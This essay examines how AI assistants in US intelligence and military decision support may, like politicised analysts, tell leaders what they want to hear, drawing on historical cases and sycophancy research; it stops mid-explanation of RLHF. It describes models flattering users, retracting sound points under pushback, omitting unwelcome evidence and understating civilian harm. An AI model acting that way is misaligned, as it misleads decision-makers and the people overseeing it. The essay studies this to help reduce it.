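# Preventing AI decision support from telling national security leaders what they want to hear

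## How intelligence reaches leaders, and where AI assistants now sit

Government analysts prepare intelligence assessments for the people who decide on war, sanctions and treaties. These are judgments about what other states and armed groups are doing, can do and may do next. Much of their value lies in the unwelcome judgments, which intelligence services have often failed to deliver. This failure is usually called politicisation, meaning that judgments follow a leader's wishes or the needs of a policy rather than the evidence. In the last few years, analysts and military staffs have begun to use AI assistants, which have a related weakness. Language models tend to shift their answers towards the user's views or wishes further than the evidence warrants, which researchers call sycophancy. Whether the old remedies for politicisation help with sycophancy depends a good deal on where in the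 process the assistant is used and who is asking it.

### One assessment, from source to briefing

*AI and Expertise*, Martin's September 2026 essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect an enemy's missiles, so she leaves gathering and interpreting the information to a service that can. Practitioners usually divide the work into a cycle of collection, processing, analysis, production and dissemination. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* credits Sherman Kent, who later ran the CIA's office of estimates, with popularising this cycle just after the Second World War.

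In a hypothetical case, a state has moved forty thousand troops to a neighbour's border, and the US president wants to know whether it plans to invade. CIA case officers ask their sources what the state's ministers are discussing. The National Security Agency intercepts communications, and satellites photograph the camps. Specialists translate the intercepts and count the vehicles in the photographs.

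An analyst, perhaps at the CIA, combines this with what she has learned from years of reading about the country. Her draft opens with key judgments, the few sentences that most readers will get to. In them she might judge, with moderate confidence, that the state probably wants to frighten its neighbour into concessions and that an invasion is less likely. Her supervisor and then more senior reviewers edit the draft, partly for clarity and partly to meet the agencies' written standards of tradecraft, the methods analysts use to reach and present judgments.

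The draft then goes through coordination. The United States has eighteen intelligence organisations, and analysts at those with a stake in the subject read the draft and may ask for changes or refuse to agree. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, may see preparations for an attack in the same photographs. These arguments are slow and can water down the text, but they also let someone with different assumptions and a different boss examine the work.

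The finished piece may go into the President's Daily Brief, a short collection of assessments for the president and a few senior officials. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, runs the brief. CIA analysts write much of it. A briefer usually presents it in person and takes questions back to the analysts.

Intelligence agencies answer larger questions with an estimate, a formal judgment about something uncertain. The most authoritative American estimate is the National Intelligence Estimate, produced by the National Intelligence Council. The council is a small group of senior specialists who each cover a region or a subject such as weapons proliferation. One of them frames the questions, oversees the drafting and takes the draft to a meeting where the agencies' representatives argue over it line by line. The agency heads approve the result, and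 an agency that still disagrees can record its dissent in the text. The process commonly takes weeks or months.

Policymakers choose what to do. Analysts describe the situation and the probable consequences of each choice, and by long custom they do not recommend a policy. Policymakers have every right to pick the questions, challenge weak evidence and disbelieve the answer. But the two roles are hard to keep separate in practice, because analysts learn from briefers and newspapers what the president hopes to hear.

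### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. Its developers first fit those numbers to an enormous body of web pages, books and computer code. They then train the model to give answers that raters prefer, which teaches it to follow instructions. An AI assistant is a system, built on such a model, that drafts, checks, summarises or debates assessments for analysts, staff or leaders. It can often search a collection of documents, and whoever deploys it can add standing instructions that the user does not see. Some assistants work as agents, carrying out a series of steps without a person prompting each one.

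The model computes its answer from all the text it receives, including the intelligence reports, the standing instructions and the user's own wording. If the analyst asks for a summary of the evidence and mentions that her office thinks the troops are a bluff, that opinion becomes part of the input and can change the summary.

### Inside the intelligence agencies

Intelligence professionals have long worried about machines. *We Have Been Here Before* (Malphurs, 2026) revisits a 1960 article on computers in the CIA's journal and finds that it was really about what a new tool might do to intelligence work. By 1964, the CIA was watching Soviet advances in artificial intelligence, according to *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026).

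Intelligence agencies first used language models for modest jobs. The CIA's Osiris tool summarises public material and lets analysts ask a chatbot about it, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), co-written by SCSP, a Washington think tank that expected AI to transform the field, criticised many managers for banning generative AI or confining it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. A more cautious essay in the CIA's journal, *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), accepted that machines might handle routine updates as long as people stayed involved.

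By April 2026 the plans were much larger. That month Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency had had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* gives a fuller account of his speech. The "coworkers" will be built into the agency's analytic platforms and will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

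Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said the AI coworkers were two years away and described the report as written entirely by a machine. Ellis's remarks in Defense One do not go that far. Neither account identifies the report's subject or readers, so it could have been a serious assessment or something closer to a summary of incoming cables.

Ellis also promised that the coworkers would not do the analysts' thinking for them, which is hard to reconcile with having them draft key judgments. In the border case, the choice between "probably" and "may" in the first sentence is a large part of the analysis, and it is the part the president will remember. If one model both drafts a paper and checks it against the standards, it can miss the same slant both times. Neither account mentions whether the CIA will use separate models for drafting and checking.

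In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, Ratcliffe (2026), the agency's director, promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" and said that no approach to new technology is free of risk. He compared the capabilities of the newest models to digital nuclear weapons. He also reported nearly 400 technology purchases in six months. Previously, a single purchase could take up to two years before its security review began. He added that good intelligence would still need judgment and that only people could decide which path to follow.

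That last assurance covers less than it seems to, because a sycophantic assistant leaves the decision with a person but distorts what the person knows when making it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that President Trump's 2026 AI memo for defence and national security agencies did not directly answer how much human involvement the use of AI tools requires.

Intelligence professionals are debating how much of their work to hand over to AI. By Martin's definition, an analyst who gives a draft to an AI assistant is delegating a second time, and the policymaker who first delegated the work may not know it. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst writing in the same month as Martin, calls for radical change in *Software-Defined Intelligence* and warns that the agencies may otherwise become obsolete. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) proposes running collection, analysis and dissemination at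 the same time, as one continuous exchange.

Others fear the speed itself. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the harm rarely appears as an immediate error. This seems the more important point for the problem of agreeable advice, because an assessment slanted towards what its reader hopes to hear can still be well written and arrive on time. People in other agencies are best placed to notice the slant, but a real-time process would have to give them less time to read the draft.

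### Inside military staffs

The armed forces have moved faster and on a larger scale. They use decision-support systems, software that takes in large amounts of data and recommends targets or plans to a commander, who keeps the formal authority to act. The best known is Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of War (the Defense Department's name for itself since 2025). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Maven puts drone video, satellite imagery, intercepts and the positions of friendly forces on one map, marks possible targets and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike them. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. The smaller staff saves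 a great deal of labour, but it also leaves far fewer people in a position to object.

The department's AI chief, Stanley, told Congress in May 2026 that Maven had over 50,000 users (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The official count is the safer of the two. NATO also has a Maven system and announced in August 2026 that it was fully operational (Military Strategy Magazine, *Strategy and AI, Part I*, 2026).

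Maven began with tasks that have right answers anyone can check, such as counting the lorries in a photograph. Language models have since extended it to work that mostly has no such answers. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the programme, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about how people will act, for which good models and direct data are lacking. No system can remove all uncertainty about what an enemy will do.

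*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that in a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their courses of action were viable. Viable meant, roughly, that the plan could work with the fuel and forces available. The vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, the trial lasted two weeks, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution". The trial showed that a machine can plan a feasible mission very quickly once somebody has prepared the problem, but it did not measure how the machine would respond to a commander whose mission was feasible but unwise.

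The Pentagon has already deployed AI for both military operations and office work. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. The Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises commanders clear options "within seconds" and says they will make every decision. GenAI.mil, which is for ordinary office work, had 1.2 million users in May, by Stanley's count. The department has since added ChatGPT and Grok to the platform's existing Gemini models, according to a September notice from the Air Force Personnel Center.

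The model behind an AI assistant can also change for reasons unrelated to its judgment. Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language functions in early 2026, when the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. According to press reports, the military was still using Claude in Maven during the war in Iran. The Pentagon has since reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google for its classified networks, though when CSIS published its account it was unclear which of their models, if any, Maven would use. The CIA also wants several suppliers. A test of how readily one model agrees with its users can therefore become outdated quickly, since the assistant may run on a different model the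 next year.

### The analyst, the staff officer and the leader

Sycophancy does different harm depending on who uses the assistant. The analyst with the border question already has a hypothesis, and an assistant that favors her view will mostly restate it in better prose. If her office knows that the president hopes the troops are a bluff, her prompt may unintentionally reflect that hope. But supervisors, reviewers and rival agencies all read her draft before the president does. Their review provides real protection, but less if they consult the same assistant, because their errors will then tend to match hers.

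A staff officer works closer to the person who decides. Canter, who has done the job at the White House, at the Pentagon and in intelligence, divides it into five steps in *Automating the Action Officer* (2026): a requirement arrives, the agency assigns it, an officer analyses the problem, the officer produces a paper or decision brief, and somebody follows the matter through. The officer rightly takes the commander's aim as given, so the AI assistant's input includes the commander's wishes from the start. This becomes a problem when the aim distorts how the facts are presented. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that plays down likely civilian harm because an accurate figure would complicate the mission. They say experiments with advanced models make this plausible, but they cite no case from the field. Their broader complaint is that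 such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

Canter worries that too much automation will make staffs lose both their critical thinking and the chain of human accountability. Richards and Arrington would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. That would keep some of the people who might object, provided they have time to. But if a staff receives its options in seconds from a system few of its members can second-guess, those people may not find anything specific to challenge.

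A leader who questions an AI model directly has none of these people in between. It is unclear how often this happens at the top of the US government. Stanley lists the president among the decision-makers Maven serves, but he did not specify whether he meant questioning a model or only looking at a shared map. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion piece, assumes that decision-makers have AI-generated insights on demand. In August 2025, Ulf Kristersson, as prime minister of Sweden, told a newspaper that he often turned to ChatGPT for a second opinion. His office said that he kept sensitive matters out of it.

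A president who asks an assistant whether the troops at the border are bluffing has probably put his own view into the question. He can rephrase it until he likes the answer, and he is unlikely to know the country well enough to notice what the answer leaves out. No other agency reads the exchange, and nobody can add a dissent. When the coordinated assessment reaches him the next morning, he will weigh it against the assistant's answer, which the analysts who wrote the assessment may not know about.

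## Shaping intelligence to please a leader: definition and four cases

Rulers have long liked reports that follow their wishes rather than the evidence, but the word for shaping intelligence this way, "politicisation", is fairly new. Warner (2019), in *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square*, dates the word to the 1930s and finds the phrase "politicization of intelligence" in English-language books only from the 1970s, after the Vietnam War had made people argue publicly about American intelligence.

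Scholars disagree about who must do the shaping and whether it must be deliberate. The political scientist Joshua Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, defines politicisation as the manipulation of estimates to reflect policy preferences, and he mostly studies the leaders who do the manipulating. Richard Betts of Columbia University, whose definition Rovner quotes, focuses on analysts and defines it as the shaping of their conclusions to fit what policymakers already favour. A CIA task force in the early 1990s defined it more narrowly, as deliberate distortion in favour of a preferred line, whatever the evidence.

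Paul Pillar, who spent 28 years at the CIA, thinks hardly any of this shaping is deliberate. In *The Perils of Politicization*, he argues that analysts know what policymakers want to hear mainly because they follow the same speeches and news as everyone else. Most of their questions are matters of degree, such as how close a regime is to a terrorist group. The evidence often doesn't settle these questions, so a slight preference at the back of an analyst's mind can tip the answer. Analysts can also keep a judgment the same but change how they present it. For example, "true, with three exceptions" and "false, with three exceptions" can describe the same facts but leave a reader with opposite impressions.

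A definition that requires deliberate distortion would miss nearly all of this. Betts's definition depends only on what happened to the judgment, so it is also easier to apply to a machine, because nobody has to establish what the machine intended.

### Error, groupthink, neglect and second looks

An estimate can be wrong and please a leader without having been politicised. In the American Civil War, Allan Pinkerton, who ran intelligence for General George McClellan, kept raising his estimate of the size of a Confederate army that McClellan was already reluctant to fight. Pinkerton was ambitious and may have wanted to please the general. But his method of counting was also badly flawed, as Rovner notes, and could have inflated the numbers on its own.

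Groupthink is harder to distinguish from shaping intelligence to please a leader. Members of a group play down their doubts because they want to agree with one another. Rovner describes a related condition, "excessive harmony", in which leaders and intelligence officers are too satisfied with each other to ask hard questions. President Kennedy had great faith in Allen Dulles, his CIA director, and Dulles assured him that the 1961 landing at the Bay of Pigs had excellent prospects. The plan depended on Cubans resenting Castro, an assumption the agency never seriously examined. But the plan was the CIA's own, and Dulles seems to have believed in it, so he had no need to change his judgment to please Kennedy.

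Tomes (2015), in *On the Politicization of Intelligence*, separates politicisation from biases of this kind partly because biases are largely unconscious. If Pillar is right that much politicisation is unconscious too, that distinction can't be quite right. A better test is whether the analysts would have reached a different judgment if the leader had wanted a different answer. Analysts who all sincerely held the same belief probably would not have. Pillar concedes that very few cases can ever be proved, because nobody can rerun history with a different president.

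Leaders can also ignore intelligence without trying to change it, which Rovner calls neglect. Israeli intelligence analysts doubted the assumptions behind the 1982 invasion of Lebanon, including the reliability of the allied Lebanese militia. According to Shlomo Gazit, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, Prime Minister Begin and Defence Minister Sharon did their best to keep the serving head out of cabinet meetings. Nobody changed the estimates, but the cabinet did not hear them. Cherry-picking can be either neglect or politicisation. A leader who only wants one supportive paper to cite is neglecting the others, but if he rewards that paper so that analysts learn which kind is welcome, he is politicising.

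Asking analysts to look again is a normal part of a policymaker's job. According to CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, a policymaker may ask whether new information changes the answer but must not press for a particular answer, either by dictating it or by mocking an analyst for missing something "obvious". Advice from 2003 in the CIA's *Tensions in Analyst Policymaker Relations* was that analysts should take the analytic part of any criticism seriously, pay more attention to gaps in the evidence, and stand by their judgment if it survived.

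Colleagues can still disagree about which kind of request they are seeing. In the 1980s Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, edited drafts closely and sent many back. Some analysts suspected that he would forward only hawkish papers, while his defenders said he was making weak drafts rigorous. Both could have been partly right. Pillar observes that managers who fear a policymaker's reaction ask tougher questions about unwelcome drafts than about welcome ones. Even if each question is fair, the papers that get through will lean toward welcome conclusions.

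### How close analysts should sit to power

Sherman Kent, the CIA's former head of estimates, is the person most often associated with the argument that analysts should keep their distance from policymakers. Analysts who share in the excitement of making policy, or who depend on policymakers for favour, will find it hard to report that the policy is failing. Rodric Braithwaite, a former chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, later warned that objectivity becomes impossible inside the "magic circle" around a leader in a crisis.

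The counterargument is that policymakers won't read analysts who keep their distance. Gates (1992) made this case to the CIA's staff in a March speech, *Guarding Against Politicization*, soon after a confirmation process in which opponents had accused him of slanting analysis of the Soviet Union. He acknowledged that even the perception of tainted analysis was deeply troubling, but warned that analysts' work would become irrelevant if they ignored policymakers' interests. As Tomes summarises the speech, Gates wanted managers to guard against bias by building a culture of openness and dissent, and analysts to do so by challenging their managers and resisting papers simplified for the sake of consensus.

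Rovner thinks that later writers exaggerated the quarrel. Kent wrote that being too far from policymakers was a greater danger than being too close. Even so, Willmoore Kendall complained in 1949 that Kent had analysts taking their guidance from unelected planners rather than from the politicians who decide. Betts also accepts a good deal of closeness. He sees nothing wrong with packaging an assessment to engage a busy reader's concerns, as long as "policy interests, preferences, or decisions must never determine intelligence judgments". Warner quotes this rule with approval.

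Distance may not matter most. Leaders are free to ignore intelligence, but Rovner argues that domestic politics leads them to risk a scandal by bending it. A leader who has publicly committed to a controversial policy wants the intelligence agencies' backing because the public assumes the agencies know secrets. Rovner tested this on three pairs of cases, covering Vietnam, Soviet nuclear forces and Iraq, and found that domestic pressures explained politicisation better than personal relationships or organisational structure did. Robert Jervis, also of Columbia, added a more private motive. According to *The Limits of Intelligence* in The Wilson Quarterly, which summarises his view, presidents need to sleep at night, and that is easier when one policy seems clearly better than the others.

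Pillar still traces the problem to structure, since analysts work in a hierarchy with policymakers at the top. He thinks more separation between the two would help but would make the analysis somewhat less relevant. The two views are partly compatible, because the hierarchy is constant but analysts feel it most when the leader has already told the public the answer.

### Reporting to Stalin, 1941

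Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Soviet agents and diplomats warned Moscow many times. Stalin did not want to believe them, because that would have meant admitting he had been naive to sign a non-aggression treaty with Hitler two years earlier. He also feared provoking Germany and, as Rovner recounts, suspected that British warnings were a trick to draw him into the war.

The warnings from military agents went through General Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence. His predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had lost the post in 1940 after clashing with the leadership, and the secret police later arrested and shot him. On 20 March 1941 Golikov sent Stalin a report listing several German attack plans that his sources had described. One of them, with three army groups driving towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, was close to the real plan. But the report also gave Stalin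 reasons to disregard this evidence. Golikov concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after defeating Britain or making peace with it, and he dismissed talk of war that spring as disinformation from British, or perhaps even German, intelligence.

Stalin was hostile to officials who passed on a warning without softening it. On 17 June 1941 the state security chief, Vsevolod Merkulov, forwarded a report from an agent in the German air ministry that Germany had completed its preparations and could attack at any time. Stalin wrote an obscenity on the report and called the source a disinformer, five days before Germany invaded.

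Rovner classifies Stalin's behaviour as neglect, and it certainly was, but Golikov's conclusion looks like politicisation. He could have been honestly wrong, because most British officials also wrongly expected Hitler to make demands before he attacked. The evidence that fear played a part comes mainly from Golikov himself. According to the Soviet historian Viktor Anfilov, Golikov admitted in the 1960s that he had been afraid of Stalin and had fitted his conclusions to Stalin's opinion. Golikov had an interest in blaming the catastrophe on Stalin, who was long dead by then, but the admission fits both what Golikov wrote and what happened to Proskurov.

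### Counting the enemy in Vietnam, 1967

The Vietnam dispute was over the number of communist fighters in the South. President Johnson and his commanders wanted to show that the war was going well, and a shrinking enemy force would be the obvious evidence. General William Westmoreland's headquarters in Saigon put the total at just under 300,000. Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst, had read captured documents that listed about 50,000 guerrillas and militia in a single province where the official count was 4,500. He and some of his colleagues came to believe the true total was around half a million or more.

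Part-time village militias made up much of the gap. The military had a reasonable argument for leaving them out, since many were old men, women and teenagers who had few weapons and stayed near home. Adams's side replied that the militias laid many of the mines and booby traps that killed and wounded American soldiers. But the command also wanted to leave them out because of how the higher total would look. In August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, cabled Washington that it would clash with the image of success the command had been presenting, and that the press would draw gloomy conclusions from it.

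The agencies argued over a draft estimate for months. In September, according to Pillar, the CIA's senior negotiator reported that the circle had been "squared". The agencies had defined the total to exclude the militias, which kept the headline number below the military's ceiling. In the final estimate that November, they put communist military forces at 223,000 to 248,000. Readers could find a fuller picture only in the footnotes and back pages. Nobody had to write down a count he believed to be false, which probably made the deal easier for the CIA to accept.

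Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, treats this as the classic case of direct manipulation. Curlee (2026) writes in *What They Want to Hear* that the scale of the communists' Tet Offensive a few months later exposed the suppressed numbers. Tet did destroy the impression of steady progress, but it is weaker evidence on the count itself, because there were roughly 80,000 attackers and both disputed totals were large enough to include that many.

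The pressure sometimes came from inside the CIA. John McCone, its director under Kennedy, had lost standing at the White House after the agencies judged in 1962 that the Soviets were unlikely to put missiles in Cuba. A few months later he sent back a pessimistic draft on Vietnam and told the analysts to heed officials who were more optimistic, so they revised it. When the war went as badly as the analysts had first expected, McCone apologised and promised not to do it again.

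Curlee describes a cruder episode from her own career. In Baghdad in March 2005, a general sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and changed "minimal progress" to "progress". He was due to speak to the president within the hour, and she printed the new version for him.

### Iraq's weapons, 2002 to 2003

Nobody has found direct evidence that intelligence agencies shaped their 2002 estimate on Iraq to please policymakers. Members of Congress asked for the estimate that autumn before voting on whether to authorise war, and the agencies prepared it in a few weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The estimate, issued in October, was also markedly more alarming than earlier ones. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence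 Failures* (2004) concluded that this shift suggests undue influence by policymakers but does not prove it.

Two official inquiries looked for analysts who had changed a judgment under pressure from officials. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that it had found none. The Silberman-Robb commission, appointed by President Bush, reached the same conclusion in March 2005, but added that analysts had worked in a climate that did not encourage doubt about what nearly everyone believed. Tomes points out that Republicans controlled the Senate when its committee reported, and that the committee's Democrats thought it had avoided the main issue of how the administration had skewed the intelligence. The parties put off that question to a second report, published in 2008.

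In an exchange quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, Jervis argued that if politicisation explained the estimates on Iraq, they should have converged on what the White House wanted. The estimates of Iraq's supposed links to terrorism never did, although the pressure was heavy enough for the head of CIA analysis, Jami Miscik, to threaten to resign. The weapons estimates have other plausible explanations. UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, as Rovner notes, so analysts had to reason from Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. Intelligence services in several countries that opposed the war also believed that he had weapons, and they had no reason to please President Bush.

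Pillar, then the senior American intelligence officer for the region, thinks the inquiries were looking for the wrong thing. He argues that arm-twisting is rare, because it is crude and analysts resent it. Far more often, analysts give less scrutiny to conclusions they know will be welcome, and he is almost certain that this happened with the weapons. Hardly anyone asked searching questions about less obvious explanations for Saddam's behaviour, one of which turned out to be true. Pillar's account also answers Jervis. The agencies had spent so much energy fighting the claims about terrorism that they were reluctant to start another fight, and they already shared the belief that Iraq had weapons.

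Pillar uses a case from August 1964 to show how little pressure it takes to shape intelligence. Analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from unclear intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers. An agency historian later called the decision an "analytic coin toss". The Johnson administration wanted to declare that there had been an attack. The analysts reported one, and later research suggests they were wrong.

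Two things count against Pillar's account of Iraq. He held a responsible post during the failure, so tracing it to the White House is convenient for him. His account is also very hard to refute, because it covers both the estimates that moved towards the president's view and those that did not. But Jervis's test is too demanding. It would detect only pressure strong enough to overcome analysts who disagreed, whereas Pillar claims that policy mostly sways analysts who are unsure or half persuaded.

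Most likely, the agencies would have believed Iraq had the weapons even under a president with no interest in war, and policy pressure made them sound too certain. In SMU's interview *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, Rovner says the short-term effect of politicisation is that analysts present patchy information with unrealistic confidence, because hedged estimates do not win political arguments. Rovner (2012) is blunter about Iraq and blames policy pressure for how the agencies treated their worst-case scenarios.

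The selective use of intelligence is much better documented. The administration repeatedly asked for any link between Iraq and al-Qaida, and the volume of material it received made the link look stronger than it was. A Pentagon unit, the Office of Special Plans, sent raw reports to senior officials outside the normal channels. The public heard about aluminium tubes that supposedly showed a nuclear programme and about claims that an Iraqi informant known as Curveball had made up, while the dissents stayed classified. When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council in February 2003, the CIA director sat behind him in view of the cameras.

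### The Venezuela memo, 2025

Days after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, his adviser Stephen Miller asked whether Venezuela's government was directing Tren de Aragua, a gang with members in the United States. Curlee, then on the National Security Council staff, passed the question to the National Intelligence Council, which produces national estimates. She recognised the wording, which nearly matched the legal test for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. Using the act would allow the government to deport alleged members without the normal process.

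In late February the council answered that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang. Trump invoked the act on 15 March, and on 20 March *The New York Times* reported the council's conclusion. Four days later Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the council's acting chairman, Michael Collins, to "rethink" the assessment. According to leaked emails, Kent wanted a new version reflecting "basic common sense" by the end of the week. On 3 April he wrote that it needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president.

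The council finished its second memo on 7 April and kept its main judgment that Venezuelan leaders probably sometimes tolerated the gang but were not directing its operations in the United States. The FBI partly dissented. Its analysts thought, based on interviews with detained migrants, that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members to migrate. The other agencies discounted those interviews because the migrants had reasons to offer incriminating stories. The government released the memo in early May after a freedom-of-information request, and about a week later Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

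Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Her deputy chief of staff called the two officials "Biden holdovers" and said they had lost their jobs "because they politicized intelligence", according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims*. The office also called the press account of the emails "false and fabricated".

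Analysts have preferences of their own, so the idea behind the accusation is not absurd. Warner writes that CIA economists wrongly insisted until 1970 that North Vietnam was not shipping arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. Some later admitted that they had been determined not to give the Pentagon or the White House an excuse to widen the war. John Gentry, in *The Cultural Politicization of Intelligence*, makes a similar charge about recent years and attributes a surge of leaks to employees acting against Trump. But the evidence against the economists is their own admissions to a CIA historian, whereas Gabbard's staff, in the remarks that Defense One reports, named no judgment that Collins or Langan-Riekhof had slanted.

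CSIS describes a possible innocent reason for Joe Kent's request. Several weeks had passed since the first assessment, and officials may have wanted the council to take account of new interviews with migrants. The FBI's dissent weakens this explanation because it cited reporting "as of February 2024", a year before the council wrote its first version.

The request to look again was legitimate in itself, and so was Miller's original question, since a president may ask whether the facts meet a legal test. The email of 3 April, if genuine, was not legitimate, because it gives the harm to Gabbard and the president as the reason for rewriting. The attempt alone counts as politicisation under Rovner's definition, but under Betts's it mostly failed, because the conclusion survived. Accounts differ on how much the wording changed. Reuters reported that the second version had more "context and nuance",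 while Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, a critical account, describes the language as softer.

The dismissals came too late to shape that memo, but they could shape later ones, because an analyst drafting the next assessment of Venezuela will know which answer got two people fired. Gabbard also moved the council from CIA headquarters to her own, and Just Security reports that a new group now reviews sensitive drafts before the other agencies formally see them. In *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, Betts (2025) describes a duel in which each party accuses the other of politicizing intelligence, and he judges that abuse by Trump's side far outweighs any lapses by intelligence staff. He worries more that whichever party is out of power will stop believing that the agencies are neutral.

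### What a machine could share with these analysts

Much of this could happen with an AI assistant. Pillar's analysts could infer what policymakers wanted without being told, and a language model can do the same from the wording of a prompt or from a speech in its files. The analysts also worked for approval. Pillar writes that a compliment from a senior policymaker is among the best things that can happen to an intelligence officer, and that such compliments tend to go to papers that support current policy. Preference training creates the same incentive more systematically, because developers train the model towards answers that raters like. Pillar thinks most politicisation happens through small choices of wording and order, which an assistant also makes when it drafts an assessment. A one-sided series of questions will draw one-sided material from an assistant as readily as it did from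 the agencies before the Iraq war.

A language model, however, has no career to lose and cannot be executed. The fear that Golikov described has no obvious counterpart in a model, and neither does the lesson that staff could draw from Collins's dismissal. A model that starts each conversation afresh also lacks the history that makes it riskier for an analyst to annoy a policymaker a second time.

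An AI assistant also lacks some of the things that helped analysts resist pressure. Pillar thinks blatant pressure often fails because it offends analysts' professional pride. Miscik threatened to resign, and Adams kept fighting over his numbers. An assistant may decline an instruction, but it cannot resign in protest.

Slanted answers are easier to test for in an AI model than in human analysts. A tester can ask the model the same question twice with the same evidence, change only the view that the user states, and compare the answers. In the Iraq case, nobody could find out what the same analysts would have written for a president who hoped to avoid a war.

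## Why language models agree with their users, and what reduces it

A language model is sycophantic when its answer moves further towards the user than the evidence warrants. An assistant that agrees with an analyst who is right has made no mistake, and politeness does no harm by itself. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions that must all hold: the user gives some cue about what she believes or wants, the answer shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the answer less sound. An answer can become less sound without being false, by sounding too certain or by dropping a serious alternative.

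Sycophancy takes several forms, and an analyst studying the troops at the border could encounter all of them. If she writes that she thinks the troops are a bluff, the assistant may rate an invasion less likely than it otherwise would. If it correctly points out field hospitals in the photographs and she replies "Are you sure?", it may withdraw the point even though she has given no argument against it. If she asks why the state is bluffing, it may supply reasons without mentioning that the state might not be bluffing. If she mentions what her office thinks and then asks for a summary of forty reports, it may leave out the two about blood supplies arriving at the camps.

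Omission is the hardest form to see in an intelligence summary, since every sentence that remains can be accurate. To notice it, a reader would have to go back to the forty reports she wanted the assistant to read for her. Li and colleagues warn that tests for agreement or factual error can overlook omission and slanted framing. Most of the research measures how models respond to stated opinions and to pushback, so there is much less evidence on omission, which is probably the form that matters most for a president's briefing.

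### How raters' preferences turn into agreement

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that dialogue models echo users' stated views. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy across commercial assistants, and found that, among answers of similar truthfulness and quality, raters were more likely to prefer the one that matched the user's beliefs. The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model was "overly flattering and agreeable" (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*). OpenAI said it had given too much weight in training to short-term signals of what users liked, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026).

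RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard kind of preference training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out how it can turn a small bias among raters into a large one in the model. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, a and b, and pick the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward r, a score for each answer, so that

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

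Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If one has a reward 0.2 higher, it wins about 55% of the time.

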